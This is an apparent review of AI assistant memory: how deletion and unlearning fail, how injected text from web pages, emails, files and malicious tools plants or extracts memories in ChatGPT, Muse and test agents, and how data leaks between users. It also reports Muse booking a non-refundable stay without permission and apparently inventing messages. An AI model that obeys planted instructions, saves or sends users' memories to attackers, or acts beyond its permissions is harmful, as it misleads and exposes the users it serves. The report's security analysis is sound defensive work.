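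In one example, a user says she lives in Paris. Deleting the two messages that name the city isn't enough, because a reader can still work it out from two later replies. DeLLM finds both replies by following the links.

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people, each with ten facts, and asked it to delete one fact about each. With OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano, an ordinary assistant with memory still answered 96% of questions about the deleted facts correctly. DeLLM answered 2.5% correctly, close to the 1% for a model with no memory, and correctly answered every question about the facts it was supposed to keep. She also tried deleting every message that resembled the request, in a test on 20 of these people. When this method matched DeLLM's deletion rate, the assistant correctly answered only 25.8% of questions about the other facts.

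Giving the model so few messages makes it less accurate. On a set of longer conversations, DeLLM answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 84% for a model that had the whole conversation. DeLLM also tracks only what the model writes. If the user separately mentions that she runs beside the Seine, that message has no link to the one about Paris, so it stays.

LinEra, a system by Ameur and colleagues, combines tracking with encryption. It encrypts each new memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything in the model's input when it wrote that memory. Destroying the key to item 1 would make items 3 to 6 unreadable in every copy, including old backups. In a test with the 71 planted secrets, an attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 70 after ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had its own independent key, and none with LinEra.

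The drawback is that LinEra also destroys memories that used nothing from the deleted message, if the model happened to see it while writing them. If someone deletes a share *p* of their messages, a memory made from *f* messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)ᶠ

When *p* is 1%, a memory made from 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one made from 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from 4 messages at a time. Having the model rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages restored the quality of its answers.

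LinEra's rule is awkward for a design like ChatGPT's dreaming, which builds a profile from many conversations, because almost any deletion would require a new profile. That might be practical if the provider already rewrites the profile regularly, but only if each rewrite starts from the remaining chats and not from the old profile.

Other proposals try to preserve shared summaries. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) counts the sources each summary depends on, which shows whether any remain after memories are deleted. But lowering the count doesn't remove the diagnosis from a shared summary, so the software still has to rewrite the text. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) deals with the order of these repairs, since the profile line has to be corrected before the training plan based on it.

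All these methods depend on complete records. In *AfterDeleteBench*, removing or rebuilding every summary linked to a deleted record reduced recovery to zero, but the test was designed to have no missing links. A system that adds tracking later would have to guess the origins of its older memories.

### Facts that several records support

Even complete tracking can't remove a fact that follows from independent records. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2026) tested this with 456 invented secrets in 15 long, fictional conversation histories. In one, a user asks the assistant to forget that her company hired a firm owned by the wife of its finance chief. Separate messages still show that the company hired the firm, who owns it, whom she married, and her husband's job. As in MemJoin, each message is harmless on its own, and none of them derives from the deleted message.

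For each secret, Zhang and colleagues marked every combination of messages that would be enough to reveal it. To remove a secret, the software must delete every message that states it and at least one message from each of these combinations. A typical secret had about 16 combinations, drawn from eight messages, but deleting an average of three well-chosen messages would break all of them.

The researchers measured recovery in two ways, using multiple-choice questions that the model could decline to answer. In one test, the model had only what the memory system's search found. In the other, the researchers gave it all the remaining evidence directly. They tested five memory systems with four models each.

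In a system that stores and searches individual messages, removing the message that stated the secret reduced correct answers through ordinary search from 91–95% to 57–60%. When given all the evidence, the model still recovered 96–99% of the secrets. The researchers then had a model choose ten more messages to delete from the 20 that best matched the request. Ordinary search then recovered only about one secret in ten, but the model could still recover more than four in ten from the remaining evidence. Across all five systems, the model recovered between 39% and 76% of secrets from the evidence.

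The search was the main obstacle, because the 20 candidates contained only about half of the relevant evidence. For example, a document naming a firm's owner may not resemble a request about a company's hiring decision. Deleting all 20 candidates helped only slightly more than deleting the best ten. The test is deliberately difficult, with several routes to every secret. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how often real conversations contain such routes.

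MEMCUT requires more than the strict standard does. An assistant that had never seen the deleted message could still work out from the other messages who owned the firm, so leaving them in place isn't necessarily a failure to delete. The user may also need them for her work. Ohrimenko suggests showing users everything the software plans to remove and asking them to confirm, which would at least let them decide how far a deletion should go.

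### Requests in ordinary language

Most people would rather ask an assistant to forget something than choose records from a list. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEMULA, a test of such requests with 50 invented conversation histories and 135 requests. The requests cover single facts, whole categories, periods of time and things the assistant could only have inferred.

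Each history has a second version in which small talk replaces the requests to forget. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could answer questions about that fact in the second version, so a system that never stored the fact gets no credit. To pass, a system has to forget the right information, resist attempts to extract it, learn similar facts afterwards, and still answer three questions about facts it should have kept.

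Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems and a plain model that received the whole conversation. The best combination passed two of 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. One wrong answer fails a request, so the systems did better on individual questions. They forgot the fact on 7% to 54% of the questions that tested forgetting.

Several systems could not act on a request to remove information. They stored the request like any other message, which could add another copy of the secret. Others forgot too much. With GPT-5.6-Luna, a system called LangMem forgot more than any other memory system in the test, but it answered only 20% of the questions about unrelated facts correctly, partly because it had stored less to begin with. The researchers could usually extract an old fact after asking a system to replace it with a new one, although these requests had seemed to work best.

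These are systems for developers, so the results don't show how well ChatGPT or Claude handles the same requests. Consumer assistants also have separate delete buttons, and the audit of five assistants found problems with those too. But the results fit a wider pattern. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works and found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling it or giving it up.

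### An edited memory that attackers could still recognise

In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) compared an edited memory with a rebuilt one, using Google's open model Gemma 3. As the model reads a conversation, it turns the text into lists of numbers that it uses when it replies. Ramesh modified the model so that the software could track which numbers came from which exchange and exclude those from a deleted exchange. For comparison, he ran the model again on the conversation without that exchange.

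In one conversation, a user first reported approval for a $350,000 mortgage and later updated the amount to $400,000. After Ramesh deleted the update, the edited and rebuilt versions both answered $350,000, but a version instructed to forget the update still answered $400,000. Across 96 test conversations, the edited version disclosed the deleted answer in 15, the rebuilt version in 13, and the instructed version in 54. The rebuilt version can disclose an answer through a correct guess or because the remaining text contains it.

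On this evidence the edit seems almost as good as rebuilding, but a more sensitive test found a difference. Ramesh used an attack that examines the probabilities the model gives to the words of a deleted answer. For a typical record, the attack scored 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. This means it could tell an edited memory from one that had never held the record about two times in three. It did better than guessing on all 16 records, but when Ramesh pooled their scores, the result fell to 0.517. An auditor who looked only at the pooled figure might have missed the difference.

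The exchange may have left traces in the numbers the model computed for later text, because the exchange was still in its context at the time. An edit can also go too far. In a smaller set of conversations, the edited model gave the deleted answer a lower probability than the rebuilt model did, and an unusually low probability can also be a clue. In a separate test on short records, editing took about 25 seconds, while rebuilding the unmodified model's memory took less than one.

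### Chats used in training

If a provider has trained a model on the chat about epilepsy, deleting memories won't remove the chat's influence on the model. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and each example can affect many of them. No particular group of weights holds the diagnosis the way a note does. A single remark may leave no trace that anyone could recover, but the user has no way to check.

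The exact solution is to retrain the model from scratch without the chat, but doing so for every request would be far too expensive for a large model. A cheaper method divides the training data among several smaller models and combines their answers, so a deletion requires retraining only one of them. This method is difficult to apply to assistants built on a single large model.

Approximate unlearning changes the finished model instead. Some methods estimate the unwanted data's effect on the weights and try to reverse it, while others train the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. This takes much less computation, but Ohrimenko notes that researchers have still extracted supposedly forgotten data from models treated this way.

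Researchers often test these methods with TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They train a model on all the authors, use an unlearning method to remove some, and compare the result with a model trained only on the others. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere. In stricter tests, researchers reword the questions, check whether an attacker can tell that a text was in the training data, or briefly train the model on related material. If the answers quickly return after this training, the method probably suppressed the information without removing it.

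Users can't yet rely on approximate unlearning to erase their data. Yao and colleagues still called it "notoriously hard to verify" in September 2026, and there appears to be no public evidence that any large provider removes one person's chats from a trained model on request. A provider can leave deleted chats out of the training data for its next model, but traces might carry over if that data includes text generated by the old one. Turning training off beforehand is therefore a more reliable way for users to keep a model from learning from their chats than deleting the chats later.

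### Why deletion is hard to prove

An outsider can prove that a deletion failed by recovering the information, but failing to recover it is much weaker evidence that the deletion worked. The assistant may be refusing to reveal the information, as Gemini may have done in the audit, or its search may have missed it, as often happened in MEMCUT. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that when a system that learns from its users stops using a memory, this doesn't show that the provider has cleaned up what the system learned from it. Automatic scoring can also miss information that was recovered. In *AfterDeleteBench*, models sometimes gave the deleted secret in the wrong format, and the scoring software counted this as a failure to recover it.

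The provider's answer may not settle the question either, because it can be honest but misleading. Chakraborttii and colleagues point out that a database lookup can correctly return no entry for a deleted record's number while the record's embedding remains in a file. An inspector could look at the file, but the provider decides which machines and backups the inspector sees, and inspecting those can't rule out a copy elsewhere.

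Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the data, destroying the key and issuing a digitally signed record of the deletion. The signature shows that the provider made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true or that the provider had no second copy of the key. In their own tests, a key they deleted from SQLite, a very common database program, could still be recovered from the file's unused space. They recommend keeping keys in dedicated hardware.

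The attestation that Meta uses for private processing could help outsiders confirm that a program was designed to delete memories properly, if they had examined the attested program. But it would not show whether copies that left the machine earlier were deleted.

Auditors could also play the guessing game with pairs of test accounts, giving a canary to one account in each pair and later deleting the canary. The number of pairs they need grows roughly as 1/*ε*², so ruling out an advantage of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 pairs, and ruling out 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000. Even then, they would learn only what the product reveals to its users.

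Keeping evidence of a deletion can conflict with the strict standard. *AfterDeleteBench* tested a filter meant to stop an assistant from saving a deleted secret again. The filter keeps a sealed fingerprint of the secret and compares new memories with it. Someone who obtained the fingerprint and its key could check whether a guess at the secret was right. A signed record of the deletion reveals less, but it still shows that the provider once held something the user wanted deleted.

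## Can outsiders plant or extract memories?

Security researchers have used a web page, a document or an email to make ChatGPT save notes its user never asked for. They have also extracted stored memories from ChatGPT and Meta's Muse. Users can delete a false memory only if they notice it, and deleting a stolen memory does not retrieve it from whoever took it. All of these attacks were demonstrations, and there appear to be no published figures on how many ordinary users have had a memory planted or stolen this way.

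### The first planted memories

Security researcher Johann Rehberger tried to plant memories in ChatGPT in May 2024, a month after the memory feature launched. His Embrace The Red blog post, *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, describes three ways a stranger's text could enter a chat: a document in a connected Google account, an image the user uploads, and a web page. The document and the image both worked. ChatGPT saved the memories specified in the text, and in a new conversation it treated those from the document as facts about him. He could create dozens of false memories at once, or make ChatGPT delete every memory it had.

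Planting memories through web pages was harder. ChatGPT read the page but at first refused to save anything from it, and Rehberger got past the refusal only some of the time. He guessed that OpenAI had quietly added protection to web browsing, and wondered why it had added none for documents and images.

With memory, a prompt injection that succeeds once can affect later conversations. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to summarise a supplier's brochure, and hidden text in the brochure makes it save a note that she prefers this supplier. Two months later, she asks which supplier to use. By then she has forgotten the brochure, and the note looks like something she told ChatGPT herself.

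OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue", meaning it didn't consider the problem a security vulnerability. He asked for the reasoning, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any. One likely reason is that the attack didn't bypass any access control. ChatGPT had permission to write memories and followed instructions from the wrong source, which looks more like a chatbot saying something it shouldn't than a break-in. Rehberger objected that a stranger could change or erase data in someone's account and affect all their later conversations. He has the better argument, since protecting data from unauthorised changes is a basic part of security, whether the flaw is in a password check or a model's behaviour.

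### What OpenAI fixed

In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a more alarming demonstration, which he later described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time the planted memory was an instruction that made ChatGPT's Mac app send everything the user typed, and every reply, to a server Rehberger controlled. The app kept doing this in new conversations, even after the user had left the web page that planted the instruction.

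The data got out because the app loaded images from outside servers, and the request for an image could carry text. Rehberger had reported this weakness in April 2023, before ChatGPT had memory. OpenAI partly fixed it in the web version that December, but the iPhone app stayed vulnerable, and the Mac and Android apps launched with the same flaw.

In September 2024, OpenAI updated the ChatGPT Mac app to block the channel used to send data out. A web page or document could still make ChatGPT save whatever its author wanted. Stealing data requires a way to get an instruction in and a way to get the data out, so blocking either one stops the theft. But an attacker who only wants ChatGPT to give bad advice just needs to get an instruction in.

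### Later attacks on ChatGPT

Two security companies, Tenable and Radware, have since found other ways to do both. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, from November 2025, describes seven weaknesses and techniques, as well as a protection that OpenAI had built in the meantime. ChatGPT had a separate model, SearchGPT, open web pages for it, and SearchGPT couldn't see the user's memories. A malicious page might mislead SearchGPT, but it couldn't get private information from it.

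Tenable found that separating SearchGPT from ChatGPT didn't stop planted instructions, because ChatGPT read SearchGPT's answers and could follow instructions in them. An attacker could plant one in a comment on someone else's blog post. In one demonstration, the instruction made ChatGPT save a memory that caused it to leak private information with every later reply.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the memory flaw. Tenable sent OpenAI a full report on 30 December 2024 and asked for updates six times by mid-March. Tenable's notice about the flaw, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, lists no fix, but its timeline ends in March 2025. By November, OpenAI had worked with Tenable to fix some of its findings, according to Tenable and The Hacker News. Tenable demonstrated the memory attack on GPT-4o and confirmed that several of its other attacks still worked on GPT-5.

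Radware's *ZombieAgent*, from January 2026, describes attacks through the connectors that link ChatGPT to a user's other accounts. A malicious email could make ChatGPT leak data as soon as the user asked for help with her inbox, and a shared file could plant a memory that continued the leak in later chats. The attacker could reach connected accounts, chat history and saved memories. In another demonstration, Radware altered a stored medical history, and ChatGPT then gave harmful advice based on it.

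OpenAI had anticipated some of this and tried to keep memory and connectors apart within a chat and to stop ChatGPT from opening an attacker's links on instructions stored in memory. Radware found gaps in these protections and reported them on 26 September 2025. Both Radware and SecurityWeek date the fix to 16 December, 81 days later. Radware told OpenAI that one version of the attack worked every time, but did not publish the number of attempts.

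These cases suggest that OpenAI's protections made attacks harder but didn't remove the underlying weakness. In 2024, Rehberger needed little more than a document containing instructions. A year later, Tenable and Radware had to combine several flaws to get data out. But in each case, ChatGPT still changed its user's memory based on a stranger's text.

ChatGPT may appear so often in this record simply because many people use it and many researchers test it. The Hacker News lists attacks from the same period on Claude's connectors and on Microsoft 365 Copilot, though it doesn't describe them as attacks on memory.

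### An attack on Muse

In November 2026 the security company NebuSec showed that a single web page could take over Muse. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse*, an article for the German site KIberblick, that in NebuSec's laboratory test Muse's conversations and stored memories went to an outside server without the user being asked to approve it, and that the researchers could alter both. They eventually reached the place where Muse keeps the logins for the user's connected accounts.

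Meta had planned for attacks of this kind by isolating Muse in a part of the user's virtual machine away from the logins, with Sentinel checking outgoing data. NebuSec had to chain three weaknesses to get through, starting with one in Muse's built-in browser. *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also describes a chain of flaws.

NebuSec says the attack affected no real users and Meta had closed all the gaps before publication. Meta hadn't publicly confirmed this when Cornelißen wrote on 22 November. Unlike the attacks on ChatGPT, this one relied partly on ordinary software flaws, which a company can usually fix for good. A model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads is much harder to fix.

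| Reported by | How the text arrived | What the attacker could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embrace The Red, May 2024 | Connected documents, images, sometimes web pages | Plant and delete memories | None at the time |
| Embrace The Red, June 2024 | Web pages or documents | Plant an instruction that leaked later chats | Outgoing channel closed in September 2024; planting still possible |
| Tenable, December 2024 | Web pages, including comments | Plant and extract memories | Some findings fixed by November 2025; unclear for memory |
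| Radware, September 2025 | Emails and shared files | Plant memories; extract memories, chats and connected data | 16 December 2025 |
| NebuSec, November 2026 | A web page | Read and alter Muse's chats and memories; reach stored logins | Before publication, according to NebuSec |

The dates for ChatGPT are those of the reports to OpenAI.

A demonstration shows that an attack can work but not how often, though laboratory tests provide some figures. *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* ("One email, and the AI assistant is already lying to you"; Antipov, 2026) reports that in an email-based test called MEMGHOST, even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved false data in 49% of cases. That figure is the success rate of deliberate attacks and does not measure how often such emails reach ordinary inboxes. *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* (Pal, 2026) describes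 another research attack, GhostWriter, which planted false memories that influenced agents' later answers and the actions they took on their own.

### Companies that want to be remembered

The best evidence of attempts to plant memories outside the laboratory comes from marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft published a survey of links designed to influence what assistants remember. These links usually sit behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled message. It contains the request for a summary that the user expects, but also an instruction to remember the company, for example as a source to trust in future.

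Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found more than 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive messages contained whole passages of advertising for the assistant to save. Free tools add such buttons to a website, so a company needs almost no technical skill to try this.

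Microsoft counted attempts, so its survey doesn't measure how well they worked. Microsoft didn't publish how many people clicked, how often their assistants saved the memory, or whether the memory changed later recommendations. It did show, using an invented website, that a click could make an assistant save the site in its memories as a trusted source. But success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour that people had reported. Its most worrying examples, such as a business owner who loses the company's reserves on cryptocurrency after biased advice, are hypothetical.

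The survey is therefore good evidence that companies have a motive to make these attempts, but weak evidence that the attempts cause harm. It may also miss many of them, because it looked at links in emails, and many people would find such a button on a website. A company that wants customers has a reason to keep trying as long as the buttons are free.

These links also avoid one of the usual protections. Microsoft tries to distinguish a user's instructions from outside content, such as the text of a web page. But when someone clicks one of these buttons, the request from the company behind the button arrives as part of the user's own message, and the assistant would have to recognise that the user probably didn't write it. Text that users paste in themselves poses a similar problem. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, assistants often stored personal facts from pasted text.

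### Measuring extraction

Researchers who study memory extraction usually fill a test agent with known records, attack it, and count what comes out. The record extraction rate is the share of stored records that the attacker recovers:

record extraction rate = different records recovered ÷ records stored

If an agent stores 200 records and the attacker recovers 50 different ones, the rate is 25%. Recovering the same record twice doesn't raise it. All records count equally, so a preferred layout for meeting notes adds as much to the rate as a diagnosis.

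The size of the memory store also affects how much an attacker can extract. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested an attack called MEXTRA on stores of different sizes. With 30 questions to one agent, the researchers recovered 31 records (62%) from a store of 50 and 59 records (about 12%) from a store of 500.

### An ordinary user who asks

In MEXTRA, the attacker is an ordinary user who can only type questions to an agent. The researchers tested two agents built on GPT-4o, one that helps clinicians search health records and one that shops online. Each agent stored 200 earlier requests from its users and looked up the most similar ones for each new request. A clinician's earlier question could reveal a patient's condition, for instance.

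Thirty questions recovered 50 records from the health agent (25%) and 26 from the shopping agent (13%). Both agents disclosed nearly every record they retrieved. The health agent retrieved four records per question, so 30 questions could have retrieved 120 different records, but the searches often returned the same ones and found only 55. The agent disclosed 50 of those. The shopping agent retrieved 27 different records and disclosed 26.

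Both agents kept all their users' requests in one shared store, so anyone who asked could receive other people's records. The researchers acknowledge this and write that separating users would limit the attack. MEXTRA is therefore a risk for a hospital or shop that builds its own agent with a shared memory, but it has little bearing on ChatGPT or Claude, which tie memories to an account.

### A tool that asks for too much

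*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that works even when every user has a separate memory store. The attacker makes a tool, such as a weather service, that people connect to their agents. Agents often send a tool information from memory that it needs, just as a medical booking service may need to know what an appointment is for. The malicious tool exploited this by getting the agent to look up more memories than the task needed and send them along.

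The test agents each held 200 records, taken either from real conversations between patients and doctors or from a research collection of long personal chats. The table shows results for the medical records with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| How often the user's requests called on the tool | Records recovered | Record extraction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 times | 160 | 80.0% |
| 20 times | 94 | 47.0% |
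| 5 times | 50 | 25.0% |
| Once | 28 | 14.0% |
| Once, with a planted memory and 200 later questions | 153 | 76.5% |

Gao and colleagues describe the 80.0% as the result with unlimited triggers (requests that call the malicious tool), though they actually used 200, one for every stored record. Few people ask about the weather that often, so the 47.0% from 20 requests is more relevant to everyday use. Even that figure depends on the user asking other questions in the same conversation after each request, which gave the attack more time.

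The last row combines planting with extraction. The tool was used once, but it left an instruction in the agent's memory that restarted the attack in later conversations. The user's 200 later questions were on the same everyday subject as the planted memory, which made the agent likely to retrieve it. When the questions had little to do with that subject, the rate fell to 42.0%. This is still three times the rate for a single use without the planted memory, though the tests also differed in other ways.

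A user might have noticed something wrong during the new attack, because the agent properly answered only 61.5% of the 200 requests in the test. But the attack was more effective and harder to notice than the older methods the researchers tried in the same setting. The best of those methods recovered 30.0% of the records and MEXTRA's recovered 3.0%, and the agent didn't properly answer any requests under any of them.

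### Why separate accounts stop only one of these attacks

Isolation means keeping each user's memory store out of reach of every other user and their assistant. Suppose a stranger opens an account and asks the assistant what it remembers about people with epilepsy. With isolation, the assistant searches only his store, so it can't return the memories of another user who has epilepsy, however he phrases the question.

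Now suppose she asks her own assistant to book an appointment through a tool whose maker is dishonest. The assistant correctly searches her memories and sends the tool what seems relevant. If the tool's reply leads the assistant to look up something else, that search also comes from her assistant and stays within her account, so software that checks whose memories are being searched will approve every search. Isolating accounts from one another doesn't prevent the leak, because the data leaves in the request to the tool.

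Isolation protects users from each other, but it could give them false confidence, because one malicious tool can take memories from everyone who connects it. Gao and colleagues add that if people log in to the tool through their assistant, the tool's maker can tell whose memories they are.

Assistants have to send some memories to tools. A restaurant service, for example, needs to know about a gluten allergy to find a suitable table. Assistants must therefore judge what each tool needs, and models did badly at similar judgements in CIMemories. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini put private facts into emails with no malicious tool involved.

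### How close the test agents are to real products

Gao and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT, Claude or any other large consumer assistant. Their closest tests used agents with the memory tool mem0 on Dify and Coze, two platforms where companies build their own agents. They ran these agents separately from other users and filled them with research data. The extraction rate ranged from 29.5% to 67.5% across six tests. Three of the six rates were above 50%, although the paper says most were. Still, the attack worked on software that businesses use, even though the researchers couldn't see how the platforms worked inside.

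Consumer assistants differ from the test agents in several ways, not all of which favour the user. The test agents had 200 records, about six times as many as the average ChatGPT user in Dash and colleagues' study, and many of the records were medical. A smaller store holds less to steal, but an attacker could empty it sooner. The test agents also looked up only a few records at a time, so the attacker needed many searches. If an assistant puts its whole list of saved memories into every prompt, as Pulipaka and colleagues believe the large products usually do, the attacker doesn't need to search, and the user is protected only if the model refuses to send the memories.

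Commercial assistants also have barriers that the test agents lacked. By late 2025, ChatGPT restricted using memory and connectors together, which would have made this attack harder. But Radware got around the restrictions, and they may have changed since, because OpenAI now lists connected apps among the sources that ChatGPT's memory can use. Gao and colleagues tried two defences, which reduced extraction but didn't stop it.

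GPT-5-mini is also smaller and older than the models behind today's main assistants. Newer models may be better both at recognising suspicious requests and at carrying them out. The results on the test agents are a good reason to examine commercial products, but the 47% figure is not an estimate of the share of a ChatGPT user's memories that a malicious connector would obtain.

The attacks on ChatGPT leave a similar gap, because none of the researchers tested the memory summary that ChatGPT now writes in the background. In each attack, the planted text went into saved memories. Saving a memory can produce a "Memory updated" notice, which Rehberger advised users to watch for. A false statement in one old chat might enter the summary without any notice, or it might get lost among hundreds of true ones.

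### What the providers reply

Microsoft gives the fullest account of its defenses. It says it filters out known kinds of prompt injection, distinguishes users' instructions from outside text, lets users inspect saved memories and watches for new attacks. It could no longer reproduce some reported attacks, which suggests that some of these defenses work, but it publishes no success rates.

OpenAI has mostly responded by fixing particular flaws, without promising to eliminate their underlying cause, prompt injection. In December 2025 it said that prompt injection against AI browsers such as its own ChatGPT Atlas may never be fully "solved", as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Planted memories depend on the same weakness, and Tenable also thinks a systematic fix is unlikely in the near future.

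These attacks were demonstrations. Radware and NebuSec published only after the companies had fixed the flaws, and neither described any real victims. Providers can fairly cite this to show how researchers and companies handle such flaws, but it isn't strong evidence that users are safe. Someone whose assistant recommends the wrong supplier because of a planted note has no particular reason to suspect an attack or report one, and the providers hold the records that might reveal it.

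### Evidence that would settle the matter

Outside researchers could measure how often a web page plants a memory by opening pairs of accounts on a current product. In each pair, the assistant on one account would read a harmless page containing an invented preference, and the assistant on the other would read the same page without it. The researchers would then check whether the assistant saved the preference, whether it showed a notice, and whether its answers differed between the two accounts weeks later. The last check matters most, because a memory that never changes an answer does little harm.

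To test extraction, researchers could connect their own tool to accounts that contain canaries and count how many canaries reach it. They would need to compare a tool that behaves normally with one that requests more information than it needs, since an assistant might send unnecessary memories to either. They would also need the provider's permission and should use only their own accounts.

A test in which every attempt fails would still leave some doubt. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit on *p*:

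*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If 300 attempts in a row failed, that would be evidence that the success rate is below about 1%. But if a popular page exposed a million users to a planted instruction, up to 10,000 of them could still end up with a false memory. The 1% limit also applies only to the attacks the researchers tried, and a real attacker would look for one they hadn't thought of.

Providers could answer part of the question much sooner from their own records. OpenAI could publish how many memories ChatGPT saves in conversations where it has read outside text, and how many of those memories users later delete. Microsoft already knows what the marketing links look like, so it could count how often Copilot saved a memory after someone clicked one.

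## Does memory stay with the right user?

One person's information can also reach another without an attack. This can happen in at least five ways, and isolation prevents only the first. The table uses the woman with epilepsy as an example.

| Route | How someone else might learn of her epilepsy | Does isolation prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in shared infrastructure | A server sends her memory summary to a stranger | Yes, if every shared part of the system enforces it |
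| A sharing feature | She shares a chat by link, and people she never sent it to find the link | No, the page is a copy made for other people |
| Memory shared by design | Her clinic's assistant tells her brother | No, staff and relatives use the same memory store |
| Pooled lessons | Her assistant sends its maker a lesson that describes her too closely | No, her own assistant sends it |
| A shared account | Her husband asks the assistant they both use | No, the system treats them as one user |

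### The caching fault of March 2023

ChatGPT's best-documented leak between users happened on 20 March 2023, eleven months before OpenAI announced memory. OpenAI explained it four days later in *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. To avoid querying its main database for every request, the company kept copies of users' information in a cache, a fast temporary store. Requests from different users shared a pool of connections to this cache. Answers came back along each connection in the order of the requests, so a server assumed that the next answer was the one it had asked for. A bug in an open-source library could break that order:

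1. A server asks the cache for Anna's list of chats.
2. The server cancels the request before the answer comes back.
3. Anna's list stays on the connection.
4. Ben's request uses the same connection and picks up Anna's list.

Usually the leftover answer was the wrong type and Ben got an error message. But if he had also asked for a list of chats, he saw Anna's. The bug became apparent when OpenAI changed its servers that morning and the number of cancelled requests jumped.

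A bug in a software library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of strangers' chats, and possibly the first message of a new chat. OpenAI found that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These included names, email addresses and the last four digits of credit cards. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug with the library's maintainers and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it.

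The same kind of fault would do more damage today if it exposed a memory summary instead of a list of titles. No large provider appears to have confirmed such a fault in an assistant's memory since the start of 2025. This is mildly reassuring, but a user who sees a stranger's details may assume the model made them up, and only the provider has the records to check.

### Suspected mix-ups in Muse

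Meta employees have reported this problem with Muse. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes more than two dozen internal posts that Reuters reviewed. Employees reported messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, orders they hadn't placed and bank balances that weren't theirs. One man was using Muse to check the weather and tides for fishing when it gave him exact balances for accounts at two named banks. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the money was someone else's.

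Meta called the examples Reuters asked about "isolated incidents". A spokesperson said that many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations and that Meta had already addressed them. According to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026), a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues in early November that built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions, and that the model seemed to respond by inventing messages, often about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security.

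This explanation is plausible, because language models can easily make up precise figures. Muse's separate virtual machines also make a mix-up between users less likely, but they don't rule one out. Muse sends some data out of the virtual machine to run the model, and then has to deliver its messages to the right person's phone. A fault in the shared systems that handle these steps could send someone a stranger's text even if nobody had entered another user's virtual machine.

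Reuters couldn't establish whether the data was real. Meta's statement covers only "many" of the messages and doesn't explain the rest. Meta could check whether the two bank balances appeared in any other user's data, but it doesn't seem to have published such a check. Until it does, these complaints should count only as suspected leaks between users. Invented balances don't violate anyone's privacy, but users who see them may learn to ignore a real leak.

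### Reading more than the user expected

Another employee's complaint is better established, but it concerns what Muse could access, and her information apparently didn't reach other users. Muse reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She didn't recall giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague then found that Muse's default setup on Android phones included permission to read notifications, which can contain the text of messages.

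Reuters reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it used the notification permission. On a Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone, according to Constantin. Meta's spokesperson said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. That may be accurate, but someone who allows notifications during setup could easily not realise that this lets Muse read messages from her sister.

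Isolation doesn't help here, because the user's own assistant read the messages on the user's phone. Signal's encryption doesn't help either, since it protects messages in transit and Muse read them after they arrived. The sister may be the most affected, because she chose an encrypted app and her words could still end up in files that Muse keeps in Meta's cloud.

Some of the other complaints had little to do with memory. For example, one employee said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

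### The 6,800 shared conversations

In October 2026, Meta suspended a Muse feature that let users share a conversation through a link. Anyone with the link could open the page without logging in. According to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026), the security firm Claroc had found more than 6,800 of these links in public records and reported the problem to Meta on 8 October.

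Services often protect shared pages by putting a long random code in the web address so that nobody can guess it. Muse's codes were long enough, but Muse put both the code and the conversation's title in the part of the address that computers look up in DNS, the internet's directory of site names. Some companies record these lookups and sell access to the records, so once somebody had opened a shared page, its full address could appear in a searchable database. Claroc's researchers had expected the links to be hard to collect, but wrote that "it took one query" (quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations*, 2026).

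The researchers opened a few hundred pages. Most were unremarkable, but some contained a small-business owner's loan application, a revenue review marked for a company's chief executive, and a property investor's addresses, mortgages and income. Another contained notes for a confidential recruitment call, including a contact's name and the meeting time.

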